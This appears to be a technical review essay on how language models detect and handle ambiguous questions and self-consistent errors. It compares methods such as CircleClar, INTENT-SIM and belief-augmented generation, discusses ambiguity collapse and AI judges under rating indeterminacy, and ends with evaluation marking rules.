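Sampling readings first scored higher with all four models, and the gain was largest with the strongest. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-off for including an answer separately for each model and dataset to maximise the score. On ambiguous database requests, sampling readings first did better with three of the four models and worse with Qwen3-30B.

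Finding more of the answers did not make ambiguity detection reliable. Tang and colleagues tested whether existing scores could detect that a *particular model* knew at least two valid answers to a question. Most performed close to chance, including the mutual information from clarification ensembling. This test is stricter than detecting whether the question itself is ambiguous, and errors in the original AmbigQA labels also lower the results. A model may list both films but know only one of the actors. If it leaves the 1967 film off its list, every second-stage score is computed as if the question had only one reading, even when the model knows both actors.

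## What other checks reveal a missed reading or a fixed error?

Whether a model can supply a reading that is missing from its list depends on what it knows. Tang and colleagues call the number of correct answers that a question admits its *world ambiguity*, and the number of those answers that a particular model can give its *model ambiguity*. If $W(x)$ is the set of correct answers to question $x$ over all its readings, they define the model's own set as

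$$M(x) = \{\, y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}$$

A language model assigns every string at least a tiny probability, so they count only answers with a non-negligible probability. To find $M(x)$ in practice, they put each annotated reading to the model ten times and included an answer if the model gave it at least nine times.

The formula and the practical test give different results when readings collapse. If a model always answers "Johansson" to the vague question but "Holloway" once someone mentions 1967, the formula counts only one answer, while the test counts two. The test is more useful here because it measures what the model could tell a user who clarified the question.

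On AmbigQA, larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest missed many of them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also argues for treating ambiguity as relative to the model that interprets the question.

### Listing answers and asking again

Tang and colleagues designed CircleClar to recover $M(x)$ without access to the correct answers. The method relies on their three conditions for valid rewritten questions, or *clarifications*: each has exactly one correct answer, that answer also fits the original question, and clarifications with the same answer count as one.

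Under these conditions, each valid answer corresponds to exactly one group of clarifications, provided that some wording can single it out. One can therefore go from an answer to a clarification and back again, and should end up where one started. For the Jungle Book question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model six times to list every answer that could be correct, then pool the lists. Suppose they contain Holloway, Johansson and Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film.
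2. For each name, have the model write a question that singles it out. For Holloway, it might add "in the 1967 film". The prompt forbids putting the name itself in the question.
3. Have the model answer each new question ten times, without showing it the name.
4. Keep a name if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times.

If the question the model writes for Bill Murray is about the snake in the 2016 film, the model answers Johansson, and Murray is removed. If the question is about the bear instead, the model answers Murray, and he is kept. The last step checks whether the same name is given again, but not whether the new question is still a reading of the original. Tang and colleagues concede that the model could change the question this way in theory, but say it does not in practice because it writes each clarification from the original question.

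The first step can help when a model's ordinary samples all follow one reading. A model that names Johansson in every ordinary sample may still include Holloway when prompted for every possible answer.

The table gives results on the 100 questions that the researchers had checked by hand. The first number is precision, the percentage of returned answers that belong to $M(x)$, and the second is recall, the percentage of $M(x)$ that the method found.

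| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers to the original question | 54 / 69 | 67 / 67 | 84 / 58 |
| One list of answers | 40 / 80 | 60 / 75 | 79 / 69 |
| Readings first | 55 / 75 | 69 / 76 | 79 / 85 |
| CircleClar | 73 / 74 | 82 / 75 | 81 / 68 |

With GPT-5.4 mini, CircleClar had an F1 score of 74, compared with 59 for a single list. Most of the benefit comes from removing wrong answers, which smaller models list more often. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 69 and 68, so the extra work helped little. Sampling readings first did better with that model because it found more of the answers.

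On the original AmbigQA, sampling readings first also had higher precision and recall than CircleClar with both GPT models. Tang and colleagues blame annotation errors for the poorer results there. For example, AmbigQA gives "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" three readings, each for a different release date, though the question is only about the latest. Their complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why CircleClar did worse than a method tested on the same annotations.

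### Answering, asking or declining

If no answers remain after the check, the model declines. If one remains, the model gives it, and if two or more remain, it asks the user which reading they mean. The researchers used the same rule to derive the correct action from $M(x)$, and averaged the success rates for the three actions. CircleClar did best in most settings. Stating the same rule in a prompt, without building the set of answers, was not consistently better than a general instruction to answer, ask or decline.

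The rule permits one form of false confidence. If a model can name the cast of only the 2016 film, $M(x)$ contains one name, so the "correct" response is just "Johansson", which misleads someone who meant the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues argue that such a model has no alternative on which it could act. It can't supply the other name, but it may well recognise that there are two films, and "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" would take only a few more words. They acknowledge that $M(x)$ leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

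### Simulated users and self-clarification

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) simulate what users might mean rather than list answers. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write one clarifying question and then answer it ten times as the user. The score is the entropy over groups of replies with the same meaning. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards or nominations. The simulated replies split 80% to 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.50.

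The score is supposed to predict which answers would improve after clarification. An answer can improve this way only if the question is ambiguous and the model knows the answer to the intended reading. INTENT-SIM beat three other methods in four of six combinations of task and model, but its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.63. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.625 for semantic entropy.

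These scores are unsurprising because the replies contain no information about whether the model can answer either reading. They also depend on a single clarifying question. If the model asks whether "the snake" means Kaa, every simulated user will say yes, and the choice of film never comes up.

Zhang and Choi also found that the benefit of clarification depends on how common each reading is. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, clarification raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when every reading counted equally. The gain fell to 10 points when they sampled readings using the original annotators' answers, because the model's first guess was more often the common reading.

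Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, use the model's own attempt to clarify the question. Their method, APA, has the model rewrite the question with any detail it can add. It then compares the model's average uncertainty over the words of the two versions. If $H_x$ is the average entropy per token of the original and $H_{\hat x}$ that of the rewritten question, the information gain is

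$$\text{InfoGain} = H_x - H_{\hat x}$$

Kim and colleagues treat a question as ambiguous to the model if the gain exceeds a chosen threshold. They then train the model to ask for clarification on these questions, and include an equal number of questions that it already handled correctly. On five test sets from outside the training data, models trained this way recognised ambiguous questions better than models trained on all 10,036 of AmbigQA's human-labelled examples. For Llama 2 7B, the method used only 3,088 examples.

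The training results are good, but the information gain is an odd measure of ambiguity. It depends on the question's wording, so it may rise because a more specific question contains more predictable words. A single rewrite also can't show how many readings the model has learned. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film would add "in the 2016 film" and could gain as much as one that has learned both readings.

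### Why did most rival methods score near chance?

Tang and colleagues tested how well different scores detect whether $M(x)$ contains at least two answers. INTENT-SIM and a modified APA were among the existing scores that mostly performed close to chance. The modified APA compares the semantic entropy of answers before and after the rewrite. CircleClar performed best overall.

Part of this result follows from the labels. Every question in these tests is ambiguous, and the questions differ only in how many of their answers the model can give. A perfect detector of ambiguous questions would give them all the same high score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that the earlier methods fail to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, which most of them were designed to do.

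The researchers also made the labels in much the same way as CircleClar makes its predictions, using the same prompt for answering clarified questions, the same number of answers and the same judge model. The main difference in the check is that a label requires nine matching answers and CircleClar requires six. If the judge wrongly treats two names as equivalent, the mistake can affect both the label and the prediction, and the prediction is then counted as correct. But the labels start from the dataset's own readings and answers, which CircleClar isn't given, so its predictions don't automatically match the labels.

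The labels don't fully explain the other methods' poor results either. Mutual information is zero for a model that names Johansson for every film, so it could in principle reflect the model's knowledge. In practice, a model may guess when it lacks an answer, so one that can correctly name both actors and one that invents a name for the 1967 film can each score 1 bit. The labels explain even less of INTENT-SIM's poor results, because Zhang and Choi's own labels already depended on whether the model could use a clarification, and INTENT-SIM did little better on those.

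A fairer comparison would include clear questions and report separately how well each method detects ambiguity and how well it detects that the model has the answers. Tang and colleagues ran CircleClar on 100 clear questions, but only to see whether it recovered the right answer. It had the highest F1 score with three of the four models, and all the methods scored about the same with GPT-5.5.

### Giving the model its own samples

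Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, leave the whole decision to the model. In *belief-augmented generation*, the model answers the question ten times and then receives those answers in a new prompt. Under the prompt's instructions, if the answers address different readings, the model should ask the user for clarification. If they contradict each other about the facts, it should decline to answer, and otherwise it should answer. An optional second round repeats the process after the user replies, but the model can then only answer or decline.

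A test of this method used 1,832 AmbigQA questions and a simulated user who had one particular reading in mind. With two rounds and the best of three prompts for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points over ordinary answering. However, accuracy excludes questions the model declined, and declining produced most of the gain for the Qwen3 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the six models, rose from 59.1% to 69.8%. With the same choice of actions but no samples, it reached 67.4%, so the samples added only 2.4 points.

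The samples also did not help Gemini choose when to ask. About 59% of all questions were ambiguous. When Gemini asked for clarification in the first round, the question was ambiguous 77% of the time without the samples and 64% of the time with them. This rate was also lower with the samples for three of the other five models.

A likely reason, according to Baan and colleagues, is that when sampled answers disagree because the model doesn't know the facts, it sometimes invents a reading to explain them. In some cases, it made up film adaptations to account for the different actors in its answers. A model that guessed three names for the 1967 snake might likewise ask the user about a Jungle Book film that doesn't exist. When the samples all agree, as Gemini's did on about half of the questions, the model has no disagreement to interpret, so this method doesn't recover a missing reading.

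The experiment also provides fairly direct evidence of a collapse of answers. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the clarified version of each question, 68.7% of its answers were right for the stated reading, but 74.2% were right for at least one reading of the original. So on 5.5% of questions, or nearly a tenth of the ambiguous ones, its answer was right only for a reading other than the one stated. The gap was 5 to 7 percentage points for the other models. Baan and colleagues suggest that a model may assume one reading so strongly that it ignores the clarification. Faulty clarifications in AmbigQA probably account for some of the gap.

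### False answers that return every time

CircleClar keeps a name if the model repeats it when answering the question it wrote for that name, but a model can repeat a false name as reliably as a true one. Suppose a model wrongly identifies Sebastian Cabot, who voiced the panther in the 1967 film, as the voice of the snake. It lists Cabot, writes a question about the 1967 film and answers "Cabot" ten times. CircleClar keeps both Cabot and Johansson, so the model asks which film the user means. The user chooses the 1967 film and gets the wrong actor. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that such errors are generally hard to distinguish from knowledge when only a model's output is available.

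Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of all errors. This fits Valentin and colleagues' results for programming.

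The definition can include errors that the model doesn't make every time. By the earlier formula for sample size, 15 matching samples rule out only alternatives with a probability of at least 18%, at 95% confidence. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely answers even less likely. If the model is choosing between two tokens, an alternative with a probability of 18% at that temperature has a probability of 32% at temperature 1. More samples or a higher temperature would probably turn up other answers for some of these errors.

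Some self-consistent errors may also be missed readings. One of the two datasets was TriviaQA, about 16% of which is ambiguous, according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues. If the reference answer is Holloway and a model always answers Johansson, the model has made a self-consistent error by this definition, even though its answer is right for the other film.

To see which detectors could catch self-consistent errors, the researchers built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which none was. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and both datasets. The researchers trained each probe in the table on one dataset and tested it on the other.

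| Detector | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. Its high scores in the middle column are inflated because that test leaves out exactly the errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. The results for the other detectors are more informative. The probe doesn't depend on repeated samples, but it still did clearly worse on self-consistent errors.

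The last row is Tan and colleagues' own proposal. They noticed that different models tend to have different fixed errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led the larger Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, train another probe on *its* activations and combine the two scores:

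$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$ that works best on validation data. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight was 1, which means ignoring the first model's activations. With Llama 3.1 70B as the checker, the second model alone scored 0.874 and the combination scored 0.879. So with a large second model, the method mostly consists of having a more knowledgeable model check the answer. But a second model doesn't have to be better to be useful, since even a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845.

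The second model would probably expose the error "Cabot" but not the missing answer "Holloway". "Johansson" is a true answer for the 2016 film, so a probe trained to recognise true answers should accept it.

### Changing the wording or suggesting an answer

A model may repeat the same wrong answer for one wording of a question but not for others. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this by spreading the same number of samples over several paraphrases. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.756 with six answers to one wording and 0.803 with one answer to each of six wordings. Twelve answers to one wording gave 0.801, so varying the wording helped about as much as doubling the number of answers.

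Using several wordings helped mainly the post-trained model. Cox and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2 7B with 12 samples per question, using their own measure, which is based on how far apart the answers are in meaning. Moving from one wording to six raised the chat version's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base version's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Part of the false confidence that comes with post-training may therefore be tied to particular wordings, though paraphrases still can't reveal a missed reading. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to phrasing.

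Iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead adds the model's previous answer to the prompt. The score is the mutual information between successive answers $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2) \log \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\, p(y_2)}$$

In theory, if a model knows both films, an earlier answer in the prompt should not change its probability of naming either actor. The two answers are then independent, and the score is 0. If the model is only guessing, the earlier answer should strongly influence the next one. For example, a model that names each actor half the time overall but repeats the previous answer 90% of the time scores 0.37.

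The method can fail in two ways. A well-informed model might treat "Johansson" in the prompt as already covered and answer "Holloway". If it always did this, it would score 0.69, higher than the guessing model. A model that answers "Johansson" regardless of the prompt scores 0, so the method can't detect a fixed error.

The experiments described earlier mostly count against this check. Tomov and colleagues and Staliūnaitė and colleagues both found that it did poorly on ambiguous questions. On NCQA, the small set of yes-or-no questions, it predicted Qwen3-14B's errors worse than random guessing would.

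*Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the alternative answer the user offers. For short factual answers, the wording of the alternative accounted for almost all of the combined effect. If models tend to adopt whatever answer appears in the prompt, their adopting it is weak evidence of what they know. In the same experiments, challenges without an alternative answer turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected answers that were wrong to begin with.

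### What the checks cost

The costs differ a great deal, and the cheapest checks tend to need special access to a model or prior training.

| Check | Work for each question | Error it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | Six lists, then 11 calls per candidate answer, plus calls to compare answers | A false answer that always returns |
| INTENT-SIM | One clarifying question and ten short replies | A wrong answer to any reading |
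| APA | One response, after fine-tuning that requires token probabilities | A wrong answer to a question that seems clear |
| Belief-augmented generation | 11 calls, or 22 with a second round | Anything on which all ten samples agree |
| Probe with a second model | One pass through each model, with access to activations and labelled training data | A missed reading, or a false belief that both models share |
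| Paraphrases | Six to 12 answers, plus the rewording | An error or omission that survives rewording |
| Iterative prompting | Several rounds, which cannot run in parallel | Any answer that never changes |

CircleClar takes 28 calls for two candidates and 50 for four, before any comparisons. CircleClar could find the answers and a second model could check each one. This combination could catch both the omitted Holloway and the false Cabot, but none of these experiments tested it. It would still miss a reading that never appeared in the first model's lists.

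Clarifying questions also take up the user's time. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier research for treating clarification as an effective remedy while overlooking the long, frustrating conversations it can cause. Zhang and Choi account for the user's time by limiting the share of questions on which a model may ask for clarification. Tang and colleagues' score for the three actions doesn't account for it, so when a model should have answered directly, an unnecessary question lowers its score no more than refusing to help.

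## What if several readings are legitimate and none is intended?

A clarifying question helps only if somebody knows the answer to it. People who ask about the snake in The Jungle Book usually have one film in mind, so they can answer one. By contrast, the American insurance case *Snell* depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The word can mean improving how land looks, maintaining its plants or altering the site more generally, and it was the court's job to choose between these readings. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, put the question to ChatGPT and got the answer that such a trampoline can be part of landscaping, although other prompts produced the opposite answer.

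Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss this case and others like it in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They define *ambiguity collapse* as a model settling on one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about what it means. This is broader than a collapse of readings, which can be seen only across repeated samples. A single response can be an ambiguity collapse, even if the next response would use a different meaning.

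Their definition also covers vague terms such as "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. "Harmful", by contrast, is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. Defining a term carefully can remove the ambiguity but still leave borderline cases.

### What is lost

People and institutions settle the meaning of contested terms all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when a model does it: one system applies its choice to a huge number of users, those users tend to treat the output as a finished answer, and there is usually no named decision-maker or right of appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also list nine harms at three levels.

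| Level | Harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | People stop deliberating | A museum chatbot explains what an artwork means |
| Process | Students lose practice in interpretation | A tutoring chatbot gives the green light in *The Great Gatsby* one settled meaning |
| Process | Authority over meaning moves to model developers | A judge consults a chatbot about a legal term |
| Output | Alternatives and borderline cases disappear | Answers about "democracy" repeat a few generic definitions |
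| Output | The model's values pass for neutral facts | A hiring tool names the "most qualified" candidate |
| Ecosystem | An early reading becomes fixed | A model's "toxic" labels become the reference data for later research |
| Ecosystem | Different systems all adopt one reading | Many products rely on the same few models |
| Ecosystem | Groups stop sharing a meaning | Two users receive different definitions of "equality" and talk past each other |
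| Ecosystem | People tolerate ambiguity less | Users routinely hand open questions to a model |

This argument is conceptual, and most of its examples show that a harm could occur, not how often it does. The cited research on students finds that they put in less effort when a model helps them, which may have little to do with ambiguity. The list of harms includes both monoculture, when models agree on a reading, and the loss of a shared meaning, when they disagree, so no measurement of agreement could count against the argument. The argument is about whether people can see the choice of reading and contest it.

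### Written principles and statutes

The first of the paper's three case studies concerns *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model judges responses against written principles. The evidence comes from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, in which He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude into rules. They then had five open models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations. For two, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was more than 85%.

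Those figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because one dissenter out of five is enough to break unanimity. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the five would be unanimous on only about half of the conversations. For 85% of conversations to lack unanimity, each judge would have to depart from it about 32% of the time, which is a lot for a rule meant to guide training.

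He and colleagues treat the disagreement as a defect and borrow two remedies from law. The first is to tell every judge to follow the same interpretive strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose. They tested 12 strategies on the five most disputed rules. Judges with no such instruction had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on each rule, although only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. The second remedy is to rewrite a rule until simulated interpreters agree about it. But a rule can be easy to apply consistently and still be bad. They suggest safeguards such as a penalty for long or heavily edited text, but this does not check that the new rule keeps the purpose of the old one.

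Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that reasonable people could apply the rule differently. They would worry more if all five judges had agreed, because this would hide that anyone had made a choice.

They make the same point about law. Much of the criticism of judges who consult chatbots concerns reliability. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), for example, tests models on 138 items based on real insurance contracts, asks about each in nine ways and compares the answers with human judgements. It concludes that large-scale pretraining does not prepare models for this kind of work. But a model that passed such a test would still give the judge only one answer, when the judge has to weigh several and justify a choice in public.

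### Rubrics that permit several ratings

The remaining case study is about AI judges, models that grade text against a rubric. OpenAI's rubric for political bias in ChatGPT uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently. A judge model has to pick a reading of such terms to produce a score.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a rubric allows more than one rating but the rater may give only one. Suppose half of the raters call a comment toxic and half call it not toxic. Each rater may be sure, or every rater may think both ratings are reasonable and pick one at random. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, but a platform that wants to remove anything a person could reasonably call toxic needs to distinguish them, because half of the raters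 would accept "toxic" in the first case and all of them would in the second.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the acceptable ratings from such forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when more than one rating is reasonable, for instance by including a "maybe" option. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters for every rating that could apply, which they call a *response set*.

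They asked AI judges for both kinds of rating, ten times per item, and found that a single rating can leave out other ratings the judge would accept. In a task about the fluency of summaries, they estimated that a judge that had picked a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual way of choosing a judge, by its agreement with people's forced choices, could select one that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. They had no response sets from people, so they simulated them using the range of behaviour they had seen in the AI judges. The 31% is therefore a worst case under untested assumptions about human raters, though the proof does not depend on the simulation.

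### Ignorance or a forecast of disagreement?

Researchers use the term *human label variation* for cases where people give the same item different labels and none of them is mistaken. In these cases, a model's prediction that spreads probability over several labels has two possible meanings. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that some researchers treat a prediction of 70% as the chance that the model is right, while others treat it as the share of people who would choose that label.

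Predicting how people's answers will split and predicting the majority answer call for different probabilities. Suppose people split 70/30 over whether each of 100 posts is hateful, and a model gives exactly those probabilities every time. It forecasts people's answers perfectly. But if an evaluator counts the majority label as correct, the model's top answer is right on all 100 posts while its confidence is only 70%, so it looks badly underconfident. A model that gave the majority label 99% would look much better calibrated, even though its probabilities would barely reflect the 30% of people who disagree.

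A model could also predict the same 70/30 split because it does not understand the slang in a post. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend using the predicted distribution to represent human disagreement and a separate method, such as a module trained to predict errors, to represent doubt about the model. A widely spread prediction with a low error estimate would then suggest that the model has captured real disagreement among people.

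Even a perfect forecast can mislead, because there may be no single population to forecast. If 95% of one community and 45% of an equally large one call a post hateful, the overall figure is 70%, which describes neither community. Some variation in real labels also comes from careless annotators, which is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

Models seem to predict disagreement poorly when people disagree most. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with about 32 human verdicts on each. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. The models matched people well when people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models was off by about 0.34 on average. That is roughly an 84/16 split where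 people were at 50/50. A model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 0.5.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in decisions about allocating organs, where models decide much as people do in clear cases but very differently in contested ones. That is false confidence if we interpret the models' sampled answers as a forecast of people's answers. But Russo and colleagues asked the models to judge the dilemmas, and a model might do better if asked to predict how a crowd would divide.

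### Ambiguous social situations

For someone who wants advice, the wording of a single response matters more than the distribution of many responses. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer questions about other people's behaviour, such as why a supervisor has become cold without explanation. They wrote 24 prompts about romance, teaching, work and friendship, and gave each one once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. By their count, only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the uncertainty.

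A response qualified only if it acknowledged that the situation was unresolved, did not settle on one account of what had happened or what the other person meant, and gave no advice that assumed one. The most common failings were giving advice that assumed one account and using hedged wording that still favoured one conclusion, each found in 63 responses. In 29 responses (40%), the model settled on one account.

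The sample is small, and one of the researchers coded all the responses, with no measure of whether a second coder would have agreed. The published counts are also inconsistent with the headline rate of 12.5%, which means that nine responses avoided both the unwarranted advice and the misleading hedges. All 24 Gemini responses and 23 of the 24 from GPT contained the advice, and 22 of Claude's 24 contained the hedges, so at most three responses can have avoided both. Either set of figures may be wrong, so the 12.5% rate is not usable.

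Some of the coding is also harsh. When a user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and then suggested a gentle, direct conversation. The researchers counted this advice as settling the matter. But talking to the friend makes sense under either explanation, and it is the only way to find out which is true. The 40% figure is probably closer to what most people would call jumping to a conclusion.

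### The case for choosing one reading

A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child usually wants a recommendation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose a reading to be useful, and object only when the choice leads to one of the nine harms they identify.

When a model makes decisions about people, there is also a case for choosing the same reading every time. If a moderation system labels a borderline post hateful 70% of the time, two people who publish identical posts will get different treatment in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Neither can learn the rule from the other's case. He et al. point out that courts follow precedent for similar reasons, and that American courts can strike down a law too vague to guide behaviour.

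This is a strong argument against letting random sampling decide, but not against disagreement among the people who write the rule. A platform can debate what "hateful" should cover, publish its choice, hear appeals and then apply the rule uniformly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-policy pipeline in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and the case goes to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. Like the programming tools that act only when there is disagreement, this pipeline will miss a contested case if the model gives the same verdict under every paraphrase.

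### What a uniform verdict shows

If ten samples give the same verdict on a contested question, the model will probably give it again under the same prompt and settings. People might still disagree about the answer, and the model might give a different verdict if someone described the case differently.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times out of three on 96.1% of them. When the researchers retold the conflicts from another point of view, with the facts unchanged, 17% of its verdicts changed. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers usually put them, changed 39%. That last figure comes from only 100 conflicts, chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts, so it over-represents the less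 stable ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same move changed 11%.

The prompt can also make the models more decisive. When four models received only the story, without a request for a verdict, 21% of the responses assigned no blame, compared with 2% or less under two of the structured prompts. Repeated sampling still helped somewhat to identify unstable verdicts, since conflicts with higher entropy were more likely to get a different verdict after the text changed. But this correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models.

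Varied verdicts are also hard to interpret. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated healthcare scenarios ten times each, and the median share of the most common rating was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one in five of an AI judge's ratings differed from its most frequent score. If a judge gives a response 4 out of 5 eight times and 5 out of 5 twice, both scores may be defensible under the rubric, or the difference may be noise. Averaging the ratings doesn't show whether the judge is good, either. *LLMs Judging LLMs* points out that people who rely on an AI judge's scores usually account for sampling variability but ignore uncertainty about the judge's quality.

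Semantic entropy can be lower for the more helpful model, making it appear less open to several readings. Suppose all ten of a model's sampled answers explain that a trampoline is landscaping on one reading and not on another. The answers mean the same thing, so the entropy is zero. If a second model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times, its entropy is 0.69. But each user sees only one answer, with no sign that the other exists.

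## How should an evaluation score each case?

Researchers disagree on how to mark a model's answers even when they can list a question's readings and look up the answer to each, as they can with the Jungle Book question but not with a contested word like "landscaping". A model that always replies "Scarlett Johansson" to the Jungle Book question gets full marks under one common rule, half marks under another and nothing under a third.

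### Four marking rules

The most lenient rule accepts any valid answer, whichever reading the user meant. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used it and describe it as common practice.

*Path consistency* accepts an answer only if it is correct for the reading that produced it. An early version appears in *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset of that name and asked models to pair each answer with a rewritten question that singles it out. A correct answer earned credit according to how closely its question matched the reference question. One version of the score counts only the words added to or deleted from the original question. If the reference question for Johansson adds only "2016", a model that adds "1967" gets no credit. A model that adds "live-action" also gets none, even though that picks out the same film as "2016".

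A third rule measures the distance between the model's answers and a true distribution, as Tomov and colleagues did with their Wikipedia counts. No single answer is right or wrong under this rule, and a model loses marks for giving valid answers in the wrong proportions.

The last rule gives credit for asking, as Goloburda and colleagues did for questions with a missing detail.

### Two questions and four models

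Suppose an evaluator asks four models who voiced the snake, specifying the 2016 film half the time and the 1967 film the other half. The first model names the right actor for each film, the second always says Johansson, the third swaps the two actors, and the fourth picks one of them at random. When asked what the snake is called, all four answer "Kaa" for both films.

The table shows the results for the question about the actor. As in Tomov and colleagues' experiments, an answer that a model never gives has a probability of 0.01.

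| Model | Any valid answer | Path consistency | Distance, films pooled | Distance, each film separately | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right actor for each film | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Always Johansson | 100% | 50% | 1.61 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Swaps the actors | 100% | 0% | 0 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Guesses | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The lenient rule gives all four models full marks, including the one that is wrong every time. Answer entropy ranks the model that always says Johansson as the most certain of the four. It also gives that model the same score, zero, for its correct answers about Kaa.

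Path consistency distinguishes most of the models, but a model that always answers "Johansson" gets the same score as one that guesses. Reporting the two films separately distinguishes these two, because the first model scores 100% on one film and 0% on the other, while the guesser scores about 50% on each.

The pooled distance identifies only the model that never mentions Holloway. The swapper and the guesser name the actors in the right proportions, so their pooled distance is zero. Calculating the distance for each film separately gives four different scores. Tomov and colleagues asked each question in only one form, so their experiments correspond to the pooled column.

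None of the four models asks which film the user means, so the rule that rewards asking gives them all zero on the actor question and full marks on the Kaa question. Tang and colleagues' rule makes the right action depend on what a model can answer. Under that rule, only the first model should ask, the model that always says "Johansson" should answer, and the other two should decline.

### How strict is the strict rule?

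In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), who developed CLUES, combined path consistency with a pass mark. They took questions with two or three annotated readings (leaving out any beyond the third) and sampled three answers per reading. Gemini 3 Pro compared each answer with the reference answer for the reading that produced it. A question counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its answers were correct.

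With six or nine answers per question, this threshold allows at most one mistake. Five out of six (83%) passes and four out of six (67%) fails. Eight out of nine (89%) passes and seven out of nine (78%) just fails.

The model that always answers Johansson gets three out of six and fails. The swapper gets none right and also fails. The guesser usually fails, but it has about an 11% chance (7 in 64) of passing by luck with at least five out of six. With ten answers per reading instead of three, its chance of passing would be about 0.6%.

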